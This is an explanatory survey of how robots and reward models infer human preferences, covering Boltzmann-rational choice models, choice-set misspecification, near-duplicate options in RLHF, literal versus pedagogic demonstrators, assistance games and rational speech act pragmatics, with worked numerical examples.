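To model a person who is still finding out what they like, Abdel Sadek and colleagues keep beta fixed but replace the true reward with the person's current estimate of it:

P(a at time t) ∝ exp(beta · estimate_t(a))

The estimates must approach the true reward over time, fast enough that the average error goes to zero.

The robot can then count how often the person has chosen each option and find the reward that would produce those frequencies under the Boltzmann formula. Suppose a person in the garden is indifferent for the first 50 walks and afterwards values the path at 1 more than the lawn, with beta = 1. They will take the path on about 62 of the first 100 walks, so the robot infers a difference of ln(62/38), or 0.49. After 1,000 walks, with about 720 on the path, the inferred difference is 0.94, because the first 50 walks are a smaller share of the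 total.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues bound the error of this rule and show that the average error goes to zero if the person keeps choosing every option often enough. The bound is weak when some options are rarely chosen, and the robot also has to know beta.

Their result is much weaker if the robot knows only that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks to zero. Someone who always picks the same film may like it far more than the others or like them all equally. The robot can therefore learn a best option, but not how much better it is than the others. The work is entirely theoretical, and it leaves open whether a robot can efficiently match the choice probabilities of a Boltzmann learner in the stronger sense they define.

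### The case for the simple model

Despite these problems, the Boltzmann model has practical advantages. It has one unknown coefficient for each kind of feedback, and in simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, 20 pieces of feedback were enough to estimate it well. If the reward is linear and the choices are between whole trajectories, the log-likelihood is concave in the weights, so a search for the best weights cannot get stuck at a suboptimal local maximum. A model of biased planning, by contrast, needs a form and a strength for each bias, and the robot has to solve the biased planning problem for every candidate reward.

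Shah, Gundotra and others tried in 2019 to learn general biases from demonstrations of similar tasks and, according to Hong and colleagues, concluded that this is hard without prior knowledge. According to Chan and colleagues, the method improved very little on a Boltzmann model, which Shah and colleagues attributed to the brittleness of their neural-network planner.

A fitted beta is often a reasonable compromise. In the simulation with two biases at once, it removed about four fifths of the extra regret that came from using the default instead of a perfect model. Fitting beta requires people to pursue a reward that the researcher assigns, which is much harder to arrange for someone's own preferences than for coloured squares. Ghosal and colleagues suggest fitting beta without a known reward by averaging over the possible rewards, but did not test this. They also warn against treating all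 human behaviour as Boltzmann-rational, particularly where safety is at stake.

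## Errors about which options the person had

A robot can misread a person's choice if it is wrong about the alternatives in the formula's denominator, even if it has the exact value of the person's rationality coefficient. When the choice is a demonstration, a correction or a proxy reward, the robot has to guess what else the person could have done.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who wants peanuts. The supermarket has a cheap packet with dull packaging and extra peanuts, and an expensive one with flashy packaging. The shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. If the robot knew that the shopper had noticed only one packet, the formula would give the purchase a probability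 of 1 under every reward function, and the robot would learn nothing from it.

The earlier example of a person who likes trajectory b best but doesn't know it exists shows how large the error can be. Trajectories a, b and c are worth 2, 1 and 0 under hypothesis 1, and 1, 2 and 0 under hypothesis 2, which is true. After one demonstration of a, a robot that assumes the person chose from all three trajectories gives hypothesis 1 a probability of 0.73. If it correctly assumed that the person chose between only a and c, the probability would be 0.55.

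More data widens the gap. In ten demonstrations, this person will typically choose option a seven times and option c three times. The robot with the right set of options then lowers its belief in hypothesis 1 to 0.24, because c is a more likely mistake under hypothesis 2. The robot that assumes the person had all three options reaches a belief of 0.999 in hypothesis 1.

### Five kinds of mismatch

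Freedman and colleagues classify these errors by how the robot's assumed set relates to the person's real one, and by whether the person had the best option in either set. They consider only cases where the robot's set includes the option the person picks. Otherwise the robot would see a choice it thought impossible, and could fall back on a safe policy. For the same reason, they leave out cases where only the person's set contains the best option. (That assumes the person always picks the best option. A noisy person might pick another one, and the robot would notice nothing.)

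| Class | Robot's set, compared with the person's | Did the person have the best option? | Average regret | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Smaller | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| A2 | Larger | Yes | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| A3 | Overlapping | Yes | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| B2 | Larger | No | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| B3 | Overlapping | No | 2.06 | 6.38 |

There is no class B1, because if the robot's set of options lies inside the person's, it can't contain an option the person lacks. The shopper belongs to B2.

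The regret figures come from simulations with 24 cases per class, six in each of four grid worlds. The reward depended on lava, reaching the goal and the number of steps. The robot was given the weight for reaching the goal and had to infer the other two. In each case, the simulated person demonstrated the best trajectory in their own set of options. The robot formed one belief about the weights using the person's true set and another using its assumed set, then planned with the mean of each. Regret is the true reward of the first plan minus that of the second, so it is negative when the assumed set produces a better plan.

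The median regret was 0 in every class, because the error often left the robot's plan unchanged. A few cases with very high regret produced the high average for B3, where the largest regret was 24.7, compared with 1.6 for B2 and 1.2 for A3. With 24 cases, the standard error of the B3 average is about 1.3, so the average is very rough.

Freedman and colleagues also report that the robot tended to be overconfident in A1 and underconfident in A2 and B2. This is odd, because a larger choice set usually makes a choice more informative. In the extreme case of A1, the robot's set contains only the chosen option, so the robot keeps its uniform prior and cannot be overconfident. The sign of the measure may be reversed.

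In a fifth grid world, they gave the person a more realistic bias. The person considered only trajectories that end at the goal, perhaps because the word "goal" suggests an ending. The robot also considered one trajectory that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere. The person therefore demonstrated a long route through lava, and the robot inferred that the person had rejected the lava-free trajectory. Its regret was 0.666, again measured against the plan it would have made with the person's true set of options. Overlooking one trajectory was enough to cause the error in this single constructed case.

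### When the errors cancel

A wrong choice set can also improve the robot's inference. Suppose hypothesis 1 is true, and the person knows only about a and c and demonstrates a. A robot that wrongly assumes the person knows all three options assigns probability 0.73 to hypothesis 1, compared with 0.55 under the right set. If the person knows all three options and the robot assumes only a and c, it assigns 0.55 when the right set would give 0.73.

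Freedman and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Suppose that each pair of sets is as likely as the same pair with the person's and the robot's sets swapped, and that the person would pick the same option c from either set. Then the expected regret is zero. Write R(C, c) for the true reward the robot earns after seeing c and assuming the set C. The regret is

R(person's set, c) − R(robot's set, c)

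Swapping the sets leaves c unchanged and flips the sign. Both orders are equally likely, so each regret cancels with the one from the swapped order, which makes the averages for A1 and A2 exact opposites.

The theorem offers little reassurance in practice. It requires the person to pick the same option from either set, but the shopper would presumably have bought the cheaper packet if they had noticed it. Robots may also include options that people overlooked more often than they leave out options that people had, in which case the errors would not cancel out.

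### How the inference can reverse

In class B3, the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set, and the robot then learns the opposite of the truth. Suppose each lava cell reduces the person's reward by 1. The person knows two routes, which cross 3 and 4 lava cells, and takes the one with 3. The robot thinks the person chose among routes with 0, 1 and 3 lava cells. It gives even odds to two hypotheses, that each lava cell is worth −1 or +1, and uses beta = 1.

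| Lava cells on the routes in the robot's set | Belief that lava is bad |
| --- | --- |
| 3 and 4 (the person's true set) | 0.73 |
| 0, 1 and 3 | 0.04 |
| 0, 1, 3 and 4 | 0.12 |

The person avoided lava as much as they could, but they seemed to the robot to have sought it out. In a similar simulated case, the robot inferred that the person wanted long routes with plenty of lava, when they wanted neither.

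If the robot's set contains everything the person could have done, the person's choice can't be the worst in it unless they had only one option or all their options were equally good. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards a large set. But in the last row, adding the route with 4 lava cells changes the case from B3 to B2 and only raises the belief from 0.04 to 0.12, so the robot is still badly wrong. The evidence that class A2 is beneficial is also very weak, since an average regret of −0.04 is far smaller than the variation between cases.

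### Modelling what the person noticed

Instead of settling on one set, the robot can keep several in mind. Economists call the options that a person actually examines a consideration set, and *Filtering Down to Size* (2023) describes it as an intermediate step between the menu and the choice. *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* (2023) accounts for all the consideration sets that could have contained the chosen option. For a robot, this means averaging the formula over possible sets S:

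P(c | r) = Σ P(S) · P(c | r, S)

In the example where hypothesis 2 is true, suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the person does or doesn't know about b. After one demonstration of a, it assigns hypothesis 1 a probability of 0.61. After seven demonstrations of a and three of c, that probability is 0.25, close to the 0.24 it would reach using the correct set of options. Someone who knew about b would be unlikely to demonstrate c three times and b never, so the robot can also infer from the data that the person overlooked b.

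The computation this method needs grows quickly, because each further option doubles the number of possible sets. The method also needs assumptions about how people come to consider some options and not others. Without them, it could explain almost any choice by supposing that the person never noticed the other options. The economists likewise have to restrict how consideration sets form.

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model how a driver comes to overlook objects on the road. Their simulated driver chooses which objects to think about by weighing how useful each is for planning against the effort of keeping it in mind, with a bias towards or against certain kinds of object. The driver then plans as if only the chosen objects were on the road. The robot infers the biases from the driving.

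Banerjee and colleagues tested whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could account for the behavior of a driver who tended to ignore ice. They generated 100 trajectories from this driver, gave the learner the true reward, and let it fit the driver's noise, the discount rate and an extra reward for driving on ice between traffic cones. The fitted driver was more erratic than the original and sometimes missed the goal. The original driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, but the fitted driver mostly avoided the second. In this case, no setting of the extra reward reproduced the effect of not noticing the ice.

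The attention model recovered biases about ice and cones well, but biases about parked cars less well, because the penalty for hitting one is so large that drivers attend to them whatever their bias. All the drivers were simulated and the reward was known. Banerjee and colleagues leave to future work the harder problem of a robot that has to learn the reward and the biases together.

### Near-copies of an option

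A choice set can distort the model's predictions even if it contains only options the person really had. Suppose someone can pass an obstacle on the left or the right and does not care which. With one route on each side, the formula gives each a probability of 0.5. If the modeller adds a second right-hand route an inch from the first, each route gets one third, so the predicted probability of passing on the right rises to two thirds, even though neither the person nor the obstacle has changed.

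The cause is Luce's axiom, which says that the odds between two options don't depend on what other options are available. The left route and the original right route must therefore remain equally likely, so adding a copy of the right route lowers the probability of both, when it should lower only that of the route it resembles.

The robot can mistake this for a preference. If the person goes left half the time, a robot with three routes in its denominator can fit the data only by assigning the left route a higher reward. At beta = 1, the best fit makes that reward higher by ln 2, or 0.69, even though the person is indifferent. With a robot arm, the number of near-copies on each side depends on how the modeller samples the trajectories.

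*LESS is More* (2020), by Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, proposes to divide each trajectory's exponential by how much company it has:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(beta · r(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

Here s measures the similarity of two trajectories. It is 1 for identical trajectories and close to 0 for very different ones. The sum includes ξ itself, so if the two right-hand routes count as identical, each has a sum of 2 and a probability of 0.25, and the left route's probability returns to 0.5. If the similarity of the right-hand routes is 0.9, the left route's probability is 0.49.

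In a user study, LESS explained people's behaviour better than the Boltzmann model did. Bobu and colleagues also found that LESS made inference more accurate in simulations where they knew the true reward. They then applied it to a robot arm that learned from people's demonstrations. The modeller still has to choose the similarity measure, and a poor choice could group together routes that the person regards as different.

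Counting copies is sometimes right. In the earlier carpet example, there were many ways to walk across the carpet, so finding it untouched was good evidence that people avoided it on purpose. That reasoning is sound if people who don't care about the carpet wander at random, but it fails if they first decide on a side and then pick a route.

### Near-copies in preference training

A writer can word the same answer in many ways, so text has many near-copies. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, give the example of guessing someone's favourite pet from "dog", "cat" and "feline". If people are evenly split between dogs and cats, adding "feline" should leave the probability of "dog" at one half, but the Boltzmann formula lowers it to one third.

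They tested the consequences with answers to one question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. Simulated annotators chose an informative answer about 70% of the time, however many were available. When each training query contained one short answer and one informative answer, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. When each query contained one short answer and three informative ones, its accuracy fell below 50%.

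The reversal happens because the three informative answers share 70% of the choices, about 23% each, while the short answer gets 30%. The best-fitting reward for the short answer is therefore higher by ln(0.30/0.233), or 0.25. Xu and colleagues suggest splitting such queries into pairs, but this may not help. If the winner counts as beating every answer it was shown with, the short answer averages 0.9 wins and 0.7 losses per query against informative answers, so its fitted reward is still higher.

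Standard reward-model training uses pairs of responses, which avoids this failure. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that near-copies of a response can still distort the result if annotators disagree. When annotators compare all pairs equally often, the standard method ranks responses by their average win rate, and adding a near-copy changes that average.

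Suppose annotators compare three descriptions of Paris, which focus on romance, art and food. Of these annotators, 70% rank romance first, then art, then food, and the other 30% rank art first, then food, then romance. Romance wins 70% of its comparisons and art wins 65%. If a second, nearly identical food description is added, romance still wins 70%, but art now wins 77% because everyone prefers art to food, so art moves ahead of romance even though no one's preferences have changed.

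Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Near-copies then split one share between them. In the example, giving each food description half the weight puts romance ahead again. They prove that, under this weighting, adding a close enough copy changes the learned reward by an arbitrarily small amount, provided the data match the annotators' true preferences.

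They also ran a small test on a single prompt, with real text about Paris and simulated annotators. Adding near-copies switched the top-scoring topic from romance to art under standard training, but hardly changed the scores under weighted training. They acknowledge that the test does not show how common harmful near-copies are in practice.

A new option can cause such a switch even if it isn't a copy of an existing one. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a policy trained by RLHF chose the majority's favourite of two options, but almost always chose the other of the two once the data included a third option. This failure comes from how training combines different people's preferences, so a better model of each person's choices would not necessarily fix it.

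### Which proxies the designer considered

In inverse reward design, the denominator of the Boltzmann model sums over the proxy rewards that the designer might have written. Jeon and colleagues describe these as the rewards she "may have chosen", a set that includes far more functions than anyone would think of. Freedman and colleagues tested only demonstrations, but the same errors about which options the person had can arise in inverse reward design.

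The designer in the garden example can be in the same position as the shopper with the peanuts. Suppose she does not mind grass, but starts from an old reward function that penalises it and tries only penalties of 1 and 2. Both send the robot along the dirt path, so it can learn nothing about grass from her choice between them. But if it assumes she also considered "ignore grass", it will raise its belief that grass is bad from 0.5 to 0.81.

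The robot can also infer the opposite of what she wants. If she tries two proxies that lead the robot across 3 and 4 lava cells and keeps the better one, a robot that assumes she turned down proxies leading to 0 and 1 lava cells will conclude that she likes lava. The numbers are the same as for the demonstration because a proxy's probability in the formula depends on the behaviour it produces.

Designers often work on a computer, so the robot could record which proxy rewards they ran and use those as the choice set. Active inverse reward design avoids having to guess the choice set by offering the designer a short list. If the list is longer, she may still skip some entries.

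Near-copies are common among proxies, because many different weights lead to the same behaviour. In the garden, one such copy lowered the robot's belief that grass is bad from 0.88 to 0.81. Weighting the proxies as in LESS would restore 0.88, provided the robot measures their similarity by the behaviour they produce, since the functions themselves look quite different. As with routes, whether this weighting is right depends on the person. It suits a designer who decides how the robot should behave and then finds weights to match, but not one who tries weights at random until the behaviour looks acceptable.

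## Literal and pedagogic humans

Someone who knows that a robot is learning from them may choose an action because of what it will teach the robot. Suppose a person shows a robot the way across a garden, and the robot has to work out whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who just wants to get across has no reason to prefer it to the pavement, but a person who wants the robot to learn that grass is allowed will walk on it. A robot that mistakes one kind of person for the other can draw the wrong conclusion, even if it knows every available route and the person's exact rationality coefficient.

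### Four levels of reasoning

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) defines two kinds of human and two kinds of robot in a sequence, where each after the first reasons about the one before. Below, d is a demonstration and r is a reward function.

- The literal human acts to obtain reward directly: P_H0(d | r) ∝ exp(r(d))
- The literal robot infers the reward on the assumption that the human is literal: P_R0(r | d) ∝ P_H0(d | r)
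- The pedagogic human picks demonstrations that lead the literal robot to the right reward: P_H1(d | r) ∝ P_R0(r | d)
- The pedagogic robot infers the reward on the assumption that the human is pedagogic: P_R1(r | d) ∝ P_H1(d | r)

The sign ∝ means that each expression must be divided by a sum, over demonstrations for a human and over reward functions for a robot. The formulas assume that the robot initially considers every reward function equally likely. The literal human is the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator from the earlier sections, with beta = 1. Some researchers call the pedagogic robot "pragmatic", a term from the study of language.

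### The grass example

Suppose the robot starts out thinking that grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden. If grass is allowed, the two routes are equally good and the literal human takes each half the time. If grass is forbidden, the literal human always keeps to the pavement. After seeing the human on the grass, the literal robot is certain that grass is allowed. After seeing the human on the pavement, it puts the probability that grass is forbidden at 1 / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67.

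The pedagogic human wants this robot to believe the truth. When grass is allowed, walking on it gives the robot a belief of 1 that it is allowed, while using the pavement gives a belief of 0.33. A teacher who chose in proportion to these beliefs would walk on the grass 75% of the time. A more careful teacher might choose in proportion to the squares of these beliefs, and would then walk on the grass 90% of the time. Squaring gives the Boltzmann formula with beta = 2 and the logarithm of the robot's belief in place of the reward. When grass is forbidden, both teachers keep to the pavement, because a step on the grass would convince the robot that grass is allowed.

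| | Literal | Pedagogic, with squared beliefs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often the human uses the grass if it is allowed | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| How often the human uses the grass if it is forbidden | 0 | 0 |
| The robot's belief that grass is forbidden, after seeing pavement | 0.67 | 0.91 |

The pedagogic robot's belief that grass is forbidden reaches 0.91 because a teacher would probably have walked on the grass if it were allowed. That belief is too strong if the person is literal, while a literal robot's belief of 0.67 is too weak if the person is pedagogic. In Milli and Dragan's version of the example, the pedagogic human always walks on the grass when it is allowed, so a single walk on the pavement makes the pedagogic robot certain that grass is forbidden.

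### Why a shared payoff leads people to teach

People have a reason to teach a robot if they will benefit from what it learns. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model this situation as a game, now often called an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and see each other's actions. Both receive the same reward at each step, but the reward depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. The human teaches and the robot learns whenever doing so raises their shared reward, so neither has to be instructed to.

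In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers a preference for staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, their own items are worth only 1, but the robot infers that they value both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. By the same calculation, a human should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55), whereas a literal human would do this only at 0.5.

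This example proves that a user's best response is not always to act as an expert who ignores the robot, even if the robot expects that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to depart from the assumption of expert demonstrations.

They also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid, after which the robot had to act alone. The expert demonstrator went straight to the area with the highest reward and stayed there. The instructive demonstrator visited other good areas too, choosing the trajectory ξ that maximised

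w · F(ξ) − η · ‖F_w − F(ξ)‖²

where w is the vector of true weights, F(ξ) the trajectory's feature totals, F_w the totals the robot would expect from someone with those weights, and η the importance of teaching. Over 500 random rewards per condition, instructive demonstrations left the robot with significantly less regret relative to the best policy for the true reward. The robot was literal in both cases, so the improvement came entirely from the human.

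Regret was lowest when the robot assumed a moderate amount of noise in the human's choices. A robot that assumes perfect choices expects the same trajectory under many different rewards, so a teacher cannot show it which reward is right.

### The ranking theorem

Write U(H, R) for the payoff that a human H and a robot R obtain together. It can be the reward they collect or the accuracy of the robot's inference. Milli and Dragan prove that

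U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

with 0 for literal and 1 for pedagogic. The proof takes one step for each inequality:

- U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0), because the pedagogic robot is the best response to the pedagogic human.
- U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0), because the pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does.
- U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1), because the literal robot is the best response to the literal human.

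The grass example gives the same order. The payoff is the natural logarithm of the probability the robot assigns to the truth, averaged over both possibilities. A perfect robot scores 0, and a robot that learns nothing scores −0.69.

| Human | Robot | Average log score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | −0.17 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | −0.26 |
| Literal | Literal | −0.48 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | −0.65 |

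With a literal human, the pedagogic robot does barely better than a robot that saw no demonstrations. It does a little better when grass is forbidden, but when grass is allowed, half of all demonstrations leave it 91% sure that grass is forbidden.

The proof also works for any later pair of consecutive levels. Deeper reasoning raises the possible score, but it also increases the loss when the robot wrongly assumes it. If the human applies the squaring rule again, this time to the pedagogic robot's beliefs, they use allowed grass 99% of the time. Paired with a robot that expects this, they score −0.02. But the same robot scores −1.21 with a literal human, far worse than if it had learned nothing.

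Milli and Dragan interpret the ranking as showing that the literal robot is more robust, since a literal robot with a pedagogic human does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal human. That comparison changes both the human and the robot, but a designer can choose only the robot. Each robot does better with the type of human it assumes, which is true of any two best responses. The theorem doesn't determine which mistake is worse. In the grass example, the loss is 0.17 from wrongly assuming a pedagogic human and 0.09 from wrongly assuming a literal one, so a designer should choose the pedagogic robot only if the chance that the person is pedagogic exceeds about 65%. In another game the threshold could be much lower.

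### What the proof assumes

The theorem requires each robot to be a best response to the human it is meant for. A robot that correctly assumes its user is teaching can still be wrong about how they teach. If the person uses allowed grass 75% of the time, as under the formula without squaring, a robot that expects 90% scores −0.35, while the literal robot scores −0.34. The two robots score the same when the person uses allowed grass about 76% of the time, so someone who teaches less than that is better off with the literal robot, which does not expect teaching.

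The requirement on the human is weaker. The pedagogic human need not find the best demonstration, but must do at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does. A plausible model of teaching can fail even this requirement. Milli and Dragan note that researchers typically make the pedagogic human's probabilities proportional to exp(belief) instead of the belief itself. Beliefs lie between 0 and 1, so without a multiplier the exponential favours good demonstrations only weakly. In the grass example, this person would use allowed grass 66% of the time, but would walk on forbidden grass 34% of the time. If the payoff is the chance that the robot's best guess is right, it falls from 75% with the literal human to 66% with this teacher. Multiplying the belief by 5 before taking the exponential raises the payoff to 97%.

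(When only the best guess counts, the literal and pedagogic robots do equally well in this example. Both guess "forbidden" after seeing pavement and "allowed" after seeing grass, so their different levels of confidence have no effect.)

### The case for pedagogic robots

If people do teach, a robot that interprets them literally wastes some of what they convey. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, argue that robots should take advantage of people's skill at this. Their human chooses an action with probability proportional to

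exp(beta · Q(action, robot's belief; θ))

where Q is the total reward the team can expect. (The full version also depends on the state of the world and the robot's own action.) This is still a Boltzmann choice, but Q now counts the benefit of a better-informed robot. The human teaches only as far as it helps with the task, unlike a pedagogic human whose sole aim is an accurate belief.

The human's choice of action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the robot interprets it using the same formula that models the human's choice. Instead of stopping this recursion at a fixed level, Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the last step of the task to look for an equilibrium in which the human's choice and the robot's interpretation are consistent.

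A cooking task illustrates the benefit. The robot initially believes that a person wants salad, but the person wants soup. On the second turn, the person waits instead of adding spinach. Someone who wanted salad and was trying to make this clear would have added the spinach, so the pedagogic robot infers soup and the team finishes the recipe. A literal robot sees the same actions but never works out what the person wants.

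With four possible recipes and even initial odds, Fisac and colleagues computed how often each pair would succeed.

| Human's rationality | Both literal | Both pedagogic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| beta = 1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| beta = 2.5 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| beta = 5 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Perfect | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The advantage is small for a very noisy human, who can't reliably send the signals the robot relies on. These figures don't separate the benefit of a human who teaches from the benefit of a robot that is designed for teaching, because both the human and the robot change between columns.

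*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) made larger assistance games solvable. Earlier methods searched over every rule that assigns a human action to each possible reward, and the number of these rules grows exponentially with the number of rewards. Because the human knows the reward, the new method can calculate their best action directly once the robot's plan is fixed. On a problem with three recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds. The method also allows for noise in the human's choices.

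In one of their games, the person wants either a sandwich, made from bread and meat, or a soup that also needs tomatoes. A literal human who wants a sandwich starts with bread or meat, and one who wants soup starts with any of the three ingredients. If the person picks bread, a literal robot that started with even odds raises its belief in the sandwich only to 0.60. In the optimal solution, a person who wants soup picks tomatoes, and a person who wants a sandwich does nothing. This makes no progress on the sandwich, but the robot identifies the recipe at once because it knows the person would have picked tomatoes for soup. Across games with different numbers of recipes, the optimal pair always made the right dish, while the literal pair failed up to half the time.

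Malik and colleagues also tried mismatched pairs with four recipes. The table shows how often these pairs succeeded when the robot was right about whether the human was noisy.

| Human | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedagogic, perfectly rational | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Literal, perfectly rational | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Pedagogic, noisy | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Literal, noisy | 0.48 | 0.41 |

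The noisy pairs follow the ranking theorem. Among the rational pairs, the literal human did slightly better with the pedagogic robot than with the literal one, which contradicts the ranking. This difference can't be real if the literal robot is an exact best response to the literal human. Chance could explain it, since the reported spread around each of the two figures is nearly 0.5.

Replacing a literal human with a pedagogic one raised success by at least 26 percentage points with either robot, while replacing the robot changed it by 22 points at most. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the person. Still, for noisy humans the pedagogic robot gains 22 points if the person teaches and loses about 7 if they don't, so it is the better choice if the chance of teaching exceeds roughly a quarter. In the grass example the threshold was 65%. A designer who wants to choose between the robots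 needs to know both how costly each mistake is and how often people teach. (A preliminary study by Malik and colleagues with 12 people gave some encouraging evidence that they do. The next section examines human data.)

Both studies also assume that the human and the robot have settled on the same equilibrium, though there may be several. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who presses a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Pressing red for red works, but so does pressing red for blue, provided both sides expect it. If each side follows a different convention, the robot will fetch the wrong object every time. People tend to settle on the obvious convention, although it has no mathematical advantage.

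### Speakers and designers

Linguists study the same kind of reasoning under the name pragmatics. Most people who hear "some of the apples are red" conclude that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. The standard mathematical account is the rational speech act model, which starts with a literal listener who knows only what words mean. A speaker chooses words for their effect on this listener, and a pragmatic listener interprets the words by reasoning about the speaker.

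*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) illustrates the model with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker has to identify one of them using only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". On hearing "blue", a literal listener gives each blue object a probability of 0.5. A speaker who means the blue circle could instead say "circle", which fits no other object. If speakers choose words in proportion to the probability the literal listener would give the intended object, they say "blue" one time in three for the blue circle and one time in two for the blue square. A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" therefore gives the blue square a probability of 0.60. The unused word "circle" is evidence about what the speaker means, as the unused grass was in the garden example.

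In *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020), a parameter alpha sets how strongly the speaker favours useful words and plays the same role as beta in the Boltzmann model. Squaring the robot's beliefs in the grass example corresponds to alpha = 2.

The literal human has no counterpart among speakers, because a sentence achieves nothing unless somebody interprets it. A demonstrator can collect reward without an audience, but anyone who chooses words is already reasoning about a listener. Similarly, a designer who picks a proxy reward for the behaviour it will produce is already reasoning about the agent that will receive it. *Inverse Reward Design* compares the designer to the speaker in a pragmatic model, and *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) describes the method as pragmatic inference on numerical reward functions.

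| Level | Demonstration | Sentence | Proxy reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Literal human | Acts for the reward itself | No counterpart | Writes down her true values |
| Literal robot | Assumes the person acted for the reward | Does anything consistent with the words | Optimises the proxy as written |
| Pedagogic human | Picks an action for what the robot will infer | Picks words for their effect on a literal listener | Picks a proxy for the behaviour it produces |
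| Pedagogic robot | Assumes the person was teaching | Asks why the speaker chose these words | Uses inverse reward design |

The common formula of Jeon and colleagues thus describes people who reason about the robot to different degrees. It describes a literal human when the signal is a demonstration, because the grounding is the demonstrated trajectory. A sentence or a proxy is grounded in what a literal robot would do in response, so the formula then describes someone who has already thought about the robot. Jeon and colleagues point out that "Do not go into the water" is consistent with not moving at all. A robot that uses their formula won't conclude that the speaker wants it to stay still, because a speaker who wanted that would have said so.

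They call their treatment of language equivalent to the rational speech act model. The two models have the same structure, but a speaker in the standard model tries to give the listener a true belief, while a speaker in theirs tries to bring about rewarding behaviour. These aims conflict when an exaggeration produces better behaviour than the truth.

The ranking theorem also applies to proxy rewards, with a complication. A literal designer writes down her true values, including a penalty for lava that she has never seen the robot meet. Inverse reward design disregards such a penalty, so its robot may cross lava that a literal robot would avoid. This is the mismatch at the bottom of the ranking. The middle inequality can fail, however, because the pedagogic designer judges her proxy only by the robot's behaviour in the training garden, while the payoff that matters comes from gardens she has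 not considered. If she leaves lava out, a literal robot will later do worse than it would have with her true values.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, take up this problem of unseen situations. Their speaker advises a mushroom forager and gives some weight to the patch in front of them and some to patches the forager will visit later:

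utility = present reward + (H − 1) · average future reward

H is the speaker's horizon. The speaker can either name a mushroom to pick or describe the value of a feature, such as "blue is worth −2". In simulations, speakers with short horizons often gave direct instructions or exaggerated descriptions that produced the right choice in the current patch. Speakers with horizons above 2 used only descriptions, which were more useful elsewhere.

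A pragmatic listener who knew the speaker's horizon learned more than a literal one. But if the speaker was thinking only about the current patch and the listener assumed a longer horizon, the pragmatic listener generalised too far and did worse than a literal one. Sumers and colleagues reduced this risk by having the listener infer the horizon and the reward together, though this made its conclusions more cautious.

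People can also differ in how many rounds of speaker-listener reasoning they do. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) treats this number as a parameter of each agent. A robot could in principle estimate it for its user, as it can estimate beta, instead of assuming that everyone is literal or that everyone teaches.

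## What human data show about literal and pedagogic interpretation

A designer choosing between a literal and a pedagogic robot needs to know how people behave when they try to teach. Much of the evidence comes from one set of demonstrations, which Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) collected for *Showing versus Doing* to compare people showing a task with people only doing it.

### How teaching changes a demonstration

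Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and had usable data from 58. Each person moved a circle across a small grid to a yellow goal worth 10 points. White tiles were worth nothing. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), giving eight possible reward functions. Participants practised with all eight and then went through them again, this time knowing which colours were safe.

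In this second phase, 29 people earned points worth two cents each. The other 29 also earned points, but they expected another person to watch their moves and then cross a different grid. This second group had a reason to teach, because the watcher would not see the points and whatever the watcher earned would count towards the demonstrator's bonus.

| Average per person | Doing | Showing |
| --- | --- | --- |
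| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits on coloured tiles, once the person had reached one | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

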